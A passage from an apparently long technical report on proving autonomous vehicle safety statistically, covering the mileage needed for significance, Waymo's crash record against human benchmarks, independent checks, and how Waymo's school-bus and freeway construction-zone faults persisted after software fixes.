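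| 1 | 435 million | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 964 million | 4.6 years |

Four million miles a week is roughly what Waymo's cars now drive, according to Waymo (2026).

Showing a small improvement takes far longer. Let H be the human death rate and λ the fleet's lower rate. The fleet's estimated rate has to be far enough below H that luck is an unlikely explanation, which on average takes

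n ≈ λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

miles, where 1.645 is the usual constant for a one-sided 5% test. For a fleet that is 20% safer, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles. That is the RAND figure which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites. Even then the fleet would pass only about half the time, because its count of deaths is as likely to land above its average as below. An 80% chance of passing takes about 11 billion miles.

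*Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes RAND and others for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crash numbers are low. That matters little here, because there would be more than 40 deaths in 5 billion miles, and the 275-million-mile figure doesn't depend on the bell curve.

The size of the improvement matters most in these calculations. A fleet that was 80% safer would have a nearly 90% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers within 578 million miles.

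Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety" before release. Waymo now drives 275 million miles in little more than a year, but it does so in paid service, among people who are already exposed to the risk. The conclusion about evidence before release therefore still holds.

Developers can prove more by counting events that are more common than deaths. ISO 21448, the standard for harm caused by systems that work as designed, includes an example for automatic emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. The hazard is braking for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. The developer divides the miles people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and requires the system to average at least that many miles between needless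 brakings. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers run into the car in front about once per 2.3 million miles, counting only two-car crashes. By the rule of three, about 7 million miles without needless braking would be enough to show that a system meets that requirement. The paper also reviews published methods of reducing the mileage further. All had gaps, and none could fully replace road testing.

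### What other evidence can add

The limits RAND described were already familiar in aerospace. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) regretted that the RAND report mentions neither of two analyses published more than twenty years before it.

Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand copies running non-stop. Building several versions of the software and testing each to a lower standard would get round the problem only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that checking their independence would take about as much testing as checking the whole system. The three-sensor car described two sections earlier relied on the same kind of assumption, which failed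 in fog.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question as Bayesians, who start with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revise it as evidence comes in. Someone who begins by treating every rate as equally plausible, and then sees n miles without a failure, should put the chance of another m clean miles at

n / (n + m)

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, that record alone implies an even chance of a death in the next n miles. After 275 million miles without a death, for example, the fleet would have an even chance of one in the next 275 million. Much stronger confidence has to come from evidence other than the driving.

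Matching human drivers is an easier standard than the one aircraft must meet. At 25 mph, one death per 92 million miles is one per 3.7 million hours, some 270 times more lenient than the aircraft standard of one per billion hours. A large car fleet can therefore drive enough miles to provide meaningful evidence, while an aircraft maker in the early 1990s could not fly enough hours.

The other source of confidence might be a simple, well-tested safety system that can stop the car if the learned software goes wrong. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out how much credit a developer could take for it. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for only one prior judgement: the probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious goal ε. Many patterns of belief fit that statement, and the method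 uses the one least favourable to the developer. When there have been no deaths, this puts probability θ on the car only just meeting the goal and the rest on its being slightly worse than the rate p that the developer wants to rule out. For 95% confidence, the miles needed are

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. A developer who is 90% sure beforehand that the vehicle's death rate is ε or lower needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

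If θ is 95%, meaning the developer is already 95% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, the formula requires zero miles of driving. The question is then whether anyone can justify that much confidence. The developer also has to choose θ before the driving starts, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick a value that gives the answer they want.

On the same assumptions, with θ at 90%, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, nearly four times what the ordinary method requires after one death. The least favourable belief is now that a car which meets the goal is almost perfect. Under that belief, a death would be very unlikely in a car that meets the goal, so it is strong evidence that the developer's car does not. A developer can reduce the requirement somewhat by being more specific about its beliefs, but it must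 justify each added detail.

All these sums treat the fleet's rate as constant, although developers keep changing the software.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the longest public record. It reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, driven with nobody in the driver's seat, through June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo claims it had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

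Those two figures are enough to calculate the crash counts. The exact reduction is 94.82%, so the 55 fewer crashes are 94.82% of the number expected from human drivers. That gives 58 expected crashes and 3 observed, which matches the city figures of one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

Three is a small number, so the interval around it is wide. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.8 crashes, it would see three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if the average were 0.6, it would see three or more equally rarely. Dividing both limits by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate. The same calculation for the commoner outcomes gives narrower intervals:

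| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's count | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's count, not for error in the human benchmark, which matters more for the two lower rows.

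The count of three serious crashes may rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to class an injury as serious and marks a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. Its figures to the end of March 2026 also imply three serious crashes, so it added none in the 50 million miles after the earlier count, over which human drivers would have had about eight. Missing police reports might explain some of that gap. But even if six more serious crashes came to light, for a total of nine, Waymo's rate would still be at least 70% below the human rate.

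The benefit differs by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, its cars were in 88, while human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Waymo's count doesn't separate the cases in which its car was hit from behind, but an independent study described below found that these were much more common than cases in which its car hit the vehicle in front.

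Waymo claims in its safety case, before deployment, that a software release is safe enough. It uses this crash record afterwards to check whether that process worked, not to justify the release.

### How the human comparison is built

Any claim about "fewer crashes" depends on the human rate, and Waymo's researchers had to make several choices to arrive at one.

San Francisco has about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile driven as Phoenix (0.39 against 0.10 per million miles). Waymo therefore uses crash records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages.

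The comparison covers passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo has driven few freeway miles so far and leaves them out, so the record provides no evidence about freeway driving.

**Under-reporting.** Companies that run automated vehicles must report their crashes to the regulator, but human drivers often don't report theirs. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which are probably under-reported too, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

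Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, because police data on human drivers do the same. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was parked in a proper space, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

Serious injuries are counted differently for human drivers and for Waymo. A human driver's crash counts if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. For a Waymo crash, researchers request the police report only if the company's own report to NHTSA called the injury serious or fatal. A crash that Waymo reported as "moderate" and the police as incapacitating would therefore go uncounted. Nobody outside the company can easily tell how many such cases exist, but there would have to be a great many to close a gap between 3 and 58.

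When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 instead makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are compared with human drivers.

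Robotaxis also drive some miles with nobody in the car to be hurt. Airbags go off whether or not anybody is aboard, so the airbag figures are a useful check, and they show a similar reduction.

### Independent checks

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with every crash that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving or were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, which left 736.

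Teoh and colleagues then read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same cities. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). In the two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, and other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times.

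The two analyses find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes (81% in Teoh and colleagues, 82% in Waymo's), but their crash rates differ. Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 3.77, partly because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy areas. The rates for Waymo's cars differ by a similar factor, 0.28 against 0.67, because Teoh and colleagues leave out minor complaints. The ratio between the human and Waymo rates seems fairly robust to these choices, but a Waymo rate from one study can't be meaningfully compared with a human rate from the other.

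Results by city need more careful interpretation. Waymo's rate for all crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the low San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police, and the study's data support this. Human drivers had almost the same rate of injury crashes in both cities, but 53% of recorded crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Californians apparently don't report many minor crashes, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, based on only two crashes.

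The check is less independent than it looks because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote most of the accounts that Teoh and colleagues read. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe this as a tension between access and independence, since the operator has the best data and an interest in the result. They recommend open methods and outside replication where possible. Quartz (2026) reports similar calls for more independent evaluation and notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

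Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a bar. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA called the bar "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues accept that a system can crash less often than people do and still not be safe, but they consider the average a legitimate baseline because it describes the driving that the cars would replace. A sober-driver benchmark would need the number of miles that sober people drive, which nobody records. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. According to Waymo, a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features.

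The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) recommends that such studies use the same definition of a crash for the automated vehicles and the benchmark, and match the miles by place, road type and operating conditions. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because miles per crash can mislead. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash and going from 250,000 to 500,000 both add 250,000 miles, but the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

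The checklist's lead author, Scanlon, also led the study behind Waymo's human benchmarks. That doesn't make the checklist's advice wrong, and Teoh and colleagues at IIHS follow it too. Waymo has published an assessment of its own compliance and says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. In the IIHS data, human drivers on comparable roads were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That is about double the RAND rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

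Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks incidents for attorneys, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. Waymo's most serious category contains three crashes and would include any deaths, so at most three of the crashes Waymo counts were fatal, unless police reports are still missing.

If Waymo's count is one crash, the 95% interval for its rate runs from almost zero to 93% of the human rate, so the fleet is significantly better than human drivers, though only just. With two crashes, the upper end is about 20% above the human rate, and with three it is nearly 50% above. One extra crash, perhaps one in which a speeding driver hit a stationary robotaxi, would make the difference no longer statistically significant. The human rate is itself approximate, since it isn't weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives most.

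This uncertainty may not last long. If Waymo's cars are in 80% fewer fatal crashes, the fleet would have a nearly 90% chance of showing a significant difference after about 290 million miles. If the true reduction is only 20%, it would need billions of miles.

Simulations provide indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds people already cause. But the simulations don't measure deaths of new kinds, such as the one that nearly happened when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

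### Tesla's Austin robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin shows how little a short record can prove. By late 2025, Tesla had reported nine crashes there to NHTSA. It did not publish the mileage, which journalists estimated at roughly 500,000 miles. That gives 18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 34.

For comparison, Teoh and colleagues' data include 372 reported crashes by driverless Waymo cars in 50 million miles, or about 7.4 per million. Those crashes were reported under older rules that covered more of the minor bumps, which makes Tesla's higher rate look even worse. But Waymo's rate covers four cities, and Tesla's mileage is a guess. If the true mileage were a million, Tesla's rate would fall to 9 per million.

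Whether Tesla did better or worse than human drivers depends on how serious the nine crashes were. Human drivers in Austin had about 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2024. If all nine of Tesla's crashes were bad enough to report to the police, its rate was about five times the human rate, and even the bottom of the interval is more than double it. If only two were, in line with the 22% that Teoh and colleagues found across the industry, Tesla's rate was 4 per million, close to the human rate, with an interval from 0.5 to 14.

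Reading the crash accounts would settle much of this, but Tesla redacted them. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to prohibit companies from redacting an entire account.

The cars also carried safety monitors, employees who could step in. The record leaves out any crash that a monitor prevented, so it measures the software and the monitor together, while Waymo's record covers cars with nobody at the wheel.

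### Why official reports do not rank companies

Two sets of official records look like rankings of companies. California has for years published how many miles each company's test cars drove and how often they disengaged, meaning that the human took over or the system handed back control. NHTSA publishes the crash reports that its 2021 Standing General Order requires from companies that run automated vehicles or sell advanced driver assistance.

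Ranking companies by disengagements is misleading because the rate also depends on when they tell drivers to take over. Suppose two companies have identical software that needs a driver to intervene once in 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they make nine unnecessary takeovers for each necessary one. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash is imminent. The first reports a disengagement every 10,000 miles and the second every 100,000, so the second looks ten times better, although its testing is more dangerous for everyone nearby.

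Routes affect disengagement rates as much as instructions do. One company may test in heavy city traffic and another on quiet suburban roads. The reports cover only testing on California's public roads, and driverless commercial service has come under different requirements. Waymo, Zoox and Nuro run different vehicles in different kinds of operation, so their order in a table of miles per disengagement does not show which is safest. According to Lin and colleagues, California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

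Zhao and colleagues go further and call it potentially dangerous to treat disengagements as a safety measure, because this gives developers a reason to reduce takeovers instead of risk. Better software may also make safety drivers more trusting and slower to react when it fails. However, they also fitted models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements to forecast how many to expect in future testing, which helps a company plan its own tests.

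California has since adopted rules that, according to Lin and colleagues, extend safety reporting beyond disengagements. The broader reporting may produce better data, but it makes comparison with earlier years harder.

NHTSA's crash reports cover real harm nationwide, but companies don't have to report how far they drove. In the IIHS sample, 89 of the crashes serious enough for a police report involved Waymo vehicles, 50 involved Cruise and 10 involved Zoox. Waymo may have the most because it drove the most. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the other companies' crash rates can't be calculated because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

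The crash-reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report crashes with any amount of damage. Now a crash that hurts nobody needs a report only if it causes more than $1,000 of property damage, if it involves a single vehicle, or if the automated vehicle struck something. Waymo (2025) points out that if a human driver taps a stationary robotaxi and causes $500 of damage, there is no report, but if the robotaxi taps the human's car, there is. This difference makes sense for a regulator looking for defects, but it means that no human crash statistics match the new reports on minor damage, and Waymo has stopped publishing that comparison. The change does not affect crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

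Lin and colleagues conclude from these cases that anyone using such records to compare systems should first state in writing what ability the comparison concerns, which events count, how much exposure each system had, in what conditions, and who decided what to record. Their paper does not propose a new measure or rank companies. For the crash reports, the exposure part of that statement could not be completed for any operator except Waymo. IIHS proposes the more direct remedy of requiring every company to report its miles by month and place, with and without a human aboard, and keep one record per crash.

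### Records for robots

Robots have no equivalent of even these imperfect records. US employers must report deaths and severe injuries at work to the workplace safety regulator, whatever machine was involved, but they don't report how many hours their robots ran. Companies publish totals of the work their robots have done, but researchers can't use these totals to calculate an injury rate unless the injury counts cover the same machines.

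The owner of a robot fleet could easily compute an upper bound on its injury rate. A fleet of 100 robots that works 20 hours a day accumulates 730,000 hours in a year. If nobody gets hurt, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about four injuries per million hours. Ordinary failures take much less time to measure, since 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure are enough to support a claim of 99.9% success at that site, and a busy warehouse robot reaches that number in three days. The owner would still need an accurate log of every time a worker stepped in.

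## Whether a fault found in the field stays fixed

Waymo's cars drove their 271 million driverless miles on many software releases, and a new release can introduce a fault that could not have appeared in earlier miles. This happened in the autumn of 2025, when Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo identified a cause, changed the software and filed a recall, but its cars passed more stopped school buses afterwards. US agencies have published much of their file on the case.

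Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) extended, because children may be crossing the road in front of it.

### How an update caused the fault

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long included features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

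The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, which the company dates to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street and then drove around the front of a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites a media report of the Atlanta event as the reason the agency opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought earlier events were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

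Waymo's engineers were meanwhile investigating a rise in such events, and they found the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a hotfix, a software change outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation" in its recall report. After reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses, its Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software. It knew of no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

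### The school district's count

Austin's school district has cameras on its buses that record passing cars. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations by the company's cars between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, by which time Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place.

Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November, and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest of the 19 violations to 14 November.

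Even if all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations remain unexplained. Some of the videos show cars driving past a bus's first stop arm before braking abruptly beside it, but the hotfix was mainly for cars that slowed or stopped and then set off again. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta going back to May, before the August release. The fix probably dealt with one cause among several, although Waymo says the update also included other improvements around school buses.

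The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. According to the district, Waymo refused. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers".

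Human drivers in Austin set a low standard for stopping for school buses. NewsNation reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, so Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of the total. Before the fix, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered one, which is the figure needed for a fair comparison.

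The first known violation in Austin after Waymo finished installing the fix came on 1 December. The school district's police chief, quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports, citing the district's transport director, that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district's count of violations had reached 24.

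### The remote assistant's answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was picking up children on the other side of the road. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, staff who advise the cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another car followed it.

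The hotfix was meant to stop a car from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait. In this event the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. The November fix could have passed a simulated test on this street if the simulated assistant always answered correctly.

A headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates NTSB's position, because the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The remote assistant's mistake clearly contributed, but so did a design in which one wrong "No" could send the car past a loading bus. Suppose cars ask for help at one stopped bus in ten, assistants wrongly clear them once in 200 answers, and the cars always obey. Remote assistance alone would then cause one violation in 2,000 encounters, however good the driving software was. A developer therefore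 has to measure how often its assistants are wrong and count those errors in the system's failure rate.

The NTSB also lists a violation on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The agency opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy in an earlier recall was good enough, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA (2026) stated that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

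NHTSA's statement shows that the fix did not end the violations, but not whether it reduced them. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency refers to "a large number" of incidents without giving a total. Austin and Atlanta had together reported 25 by mid-November 2025. If NHTSA's count includes all of those, more than 25 came later.

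If there were 25 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 26 in the roughly 35 since, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%, even though most of the incidents would have come after the fix. Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled over the year, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. With 100 incidents since the fix, the weekly rate would have risen by about half.

Waymo's reply has gaps too. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and an authority to issue it, so a car that passes a bus in a city without bus cameras may not get one. Waymo chose March as its starting point, which suggests that citations continued for up to four months after the fix.

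Even so, about 20 school weeks have passed since March, excluding the summer holiday. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. If its cameras kept running and the district kept sending tickets, luck cannot explain a count of zero. The two statements can both be true if the November fix removed one cause and later changes removed others, but neither NHTSA nor NTSB has yet established that this happened.

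### How long a fix has to stay clean

The simplest check on a fix is to wait and see whether the fault returns. At 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two weeks without one, if the fix did nothing at all, is

e^(−1.5 × 2) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

Two clean weeks are thus just enough, by the usual convention, to show that the fix did something. Stronger claims take longer, and the rule of three gives the clean time that each one needs:

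| Claim about the fix | Weekly rate to rule out | Clean school weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| It helped | 1.5 | 2 |
| It at least halved the rate | 0.75 | 4 |
| It cut the rate by at least 90% | 0.15 | 20 |
| It cut the rate by at least 99% | 0.015 | 200 |

Two hundred school weeks are more than five school years, and Waymo will have replaced the software many times by then.

School holidays lengthen the wait because there are no school buses to pass, so a useless fix installed in June could appear to work until August. Austin recorded no Waymo violation between 17 November and 1 December, but the second of those two weeks included Thanksgiving. If the schools closed for that whole week, the clean period covered only one of the two school weeks required, and a useless fix would go that long without a violation 22% of the time.

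Correcting for holidays also changes the result for the whole winter. Austin had six known violations between 18 November and 14 January. At the old rate, the 8.4 working weeks in that period would have produced about 12.6, and the chance of six or fewer would be about 3%. Excluding three weeks for Thanksgiving and Christmas lowers the expected number to about eight and raises the chance of six or fewer to about 30%. Austin's records from that winter therefore give no good evidence that the November fix helped there.

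Counting encounters avoids the problem, since a holiday adds none. To show that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet that meets 100 stopped buses a day could collect them in 30 school days, while one that meets ten a day would need more than one and a half school years. Even if each of the two cars in the car-park test had met a bus once a minute for four hours, the test would have produced only 480 encounters, and a perfect score would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 160. The car park also lacked the overtaking drivers and the puzzled remote assistant of 12 January.

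### What the three views can take from the case

Advocates of field feedback can cite the case as good evidence that operation finds faults that testing misses. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known event about a week after the release had spread through the fleet, and later service records showed that the fix was incomplete. However, some of the scrutiny came from outside the company. A press report led to the federal investigation, and the school district's cameras supplied a count that Waymo did not control. Finding the fault in operation also meant that children were on the road when it occurred.

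Advocates of benchmarks can reply that a stopped school bus, unlike the Cruise collision, is an easy situation to think of. Simulating a bus with its stop arm out in many positions might have revealed the fault in the August release before any customer rode with it. Some of those positions would have had to make the car appear to block the bus, because the fault depended on that. But Waymo's hotfix passed validation before release, so the tests Waymo had by then were not sufficient either.

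A safety case would state a claim, such as "the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its arm", and list the assumption that the feature for priority vehicles never overrides it. Engineers reviewing the August release could then have asked whether new predictions threatened that assumption. The case would also need a threshold at which the company restricts service. The Austin school district and Waymo disagreed about that threshold. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, who pass buses thousands of times a year in Austin. The district held that a company that knows about a danger to children should stop until it has removed the danger. A better-than-human average can justify running the service as a whole, but it is a weaker defence for continuing to operate with a known fault during hours the operator could avoid.

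### How much evidence carries over to a new release

The August release shows why miles driven with one release are uncertain evidence about the next. Developers could collect evidence from scratch, argue that the old evidence still applies, or test only what changed.

The strictest rule is to start again, counting each release's miles from zero. It suits learned software, in which a change to one part can affect behaviour elsewhere, but it makes claims about rare harm impossible. Waymo began replacing the August release after 11 weeks, which at today's four million miles a week would give 44 million miles. Showing that a release causes no more deaths than the average human driver would take 275 million miles without one. The rule can work for serious-injury crashes, which human drivers would have about once every 4.7 million miles in Waymo's cities. About 14 million miles without one, or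 three and a half weeks of driving, would show that a release is no worse than human drivers.

Testing only what changed can miss faults elsewhere in the system, as the school-bus fault shows. The change was in prediction, but the fault appeared in how cars yield to buses. A team that tested only the predictions might have found them more accurate than before. This kind of testing takes little effort, and engineers often use it for small repairs to ordinary software.

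To carry evidence over to a new release, the developer has to argue that the old miles still apply. One way is to run both releases on the same recorded situations and compare their decisions. If they differ in 2,000 of a million situations, the developer treats the other 998,000 as covered by the old record and examines the 2,000 closely. The comparison is an open-loop test, so it finds only where behaviour begins to differ. The sample also has to contain enough of the rare situations that matter. If a stopped school bus appears in one recording in 100,000, a random sample of a million would hold only about ten, so engineers need to add more.

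The conservative Bayesian method described in the previous section can quantify how much of the old release's record carries over to the new one. That record could support the developer's prior confidence in the new release, reducing the new miles needed. But the developer has to justify that confidence by arguing that the change was harmless, and in August 2025 that argument would have been wrong about school buses.

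A mixed approach seems the most defensible. Developers can pool miles from old and new releases for deaths, where they have no alternative, and restart the count with each release for frequent events such as hard braking, requests for remote help and passed buses. If those counts jump, developers have reason to stop trusting the pooled miles as well.

### Regression suites, staged release and rollback

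A regression suite, the set of tests built from past faults, can be too narrow. A test copied from the September events would check only that the car does not set off to clear the way for a bus, so it would have missed the January violation, in which the car set off for another reason. It is safer to define the test by the outcome, "the car passes a bus with its arm out", and to vary everything that might lead to it, including the assistant's answer.

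The school-bus fault also shows that the first stage of a staged release can easily miss a rare problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week. If a tenth of that fleet had run the August release for two weeks, the expected number of citations would have been about a third, with a 71% chance of none. At that scale, a 95% chance of at least one citation would have taken 18 weeks. Detection is faster when monitoring also catches violations without citations, as Waymo's did on 22 September.

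Rollback, which restores the previous release, is fast because that release has already been in service. It would have removed the interaction that Waymo blamed, but it would also have undone every improvement in the August release, and the earlier Atlanta cases suggest that the old software passed buses too. Rollback also requires the old release to work with the current vehicles. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had withdrawn each unmodified version, and whether the changed parts were interchangeable with earlier ones.

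Sometimes there is no earlier software version without the fault to return to. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones, and the recalled systems date back to March 2022. After six such events in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

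The fault recurred after this fix too. According to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every city that had them but continued testing there with trained specialists at the wheel, in effect returning its freeway service to the earlier stage of supervised operation.

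Developers can be fairly sure that restricting where or when a system works removes the exposure, which is an advantage over a software fix. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone. But the restriction reduces service, and some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Waymo accepted that loss of service for freeways but not for Austin's school hours.

Robot policies can also get worse after an update, as Physical Intelligence's box-assembling policy did at first. Such a change can be detected much sooner in a robot fleet than in a taxi fleet, if the owner logs failures and runs both releases side by side. If an update lowers the success rate from 99% to 98%, detecting the drop takes about 2,300 uses of each release, by the formula for comparing two policies. At a thousand uses of each per day, that is about 2.3 days, after which the owner can restore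 the old release.

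## How response delay is measured in deployed systems

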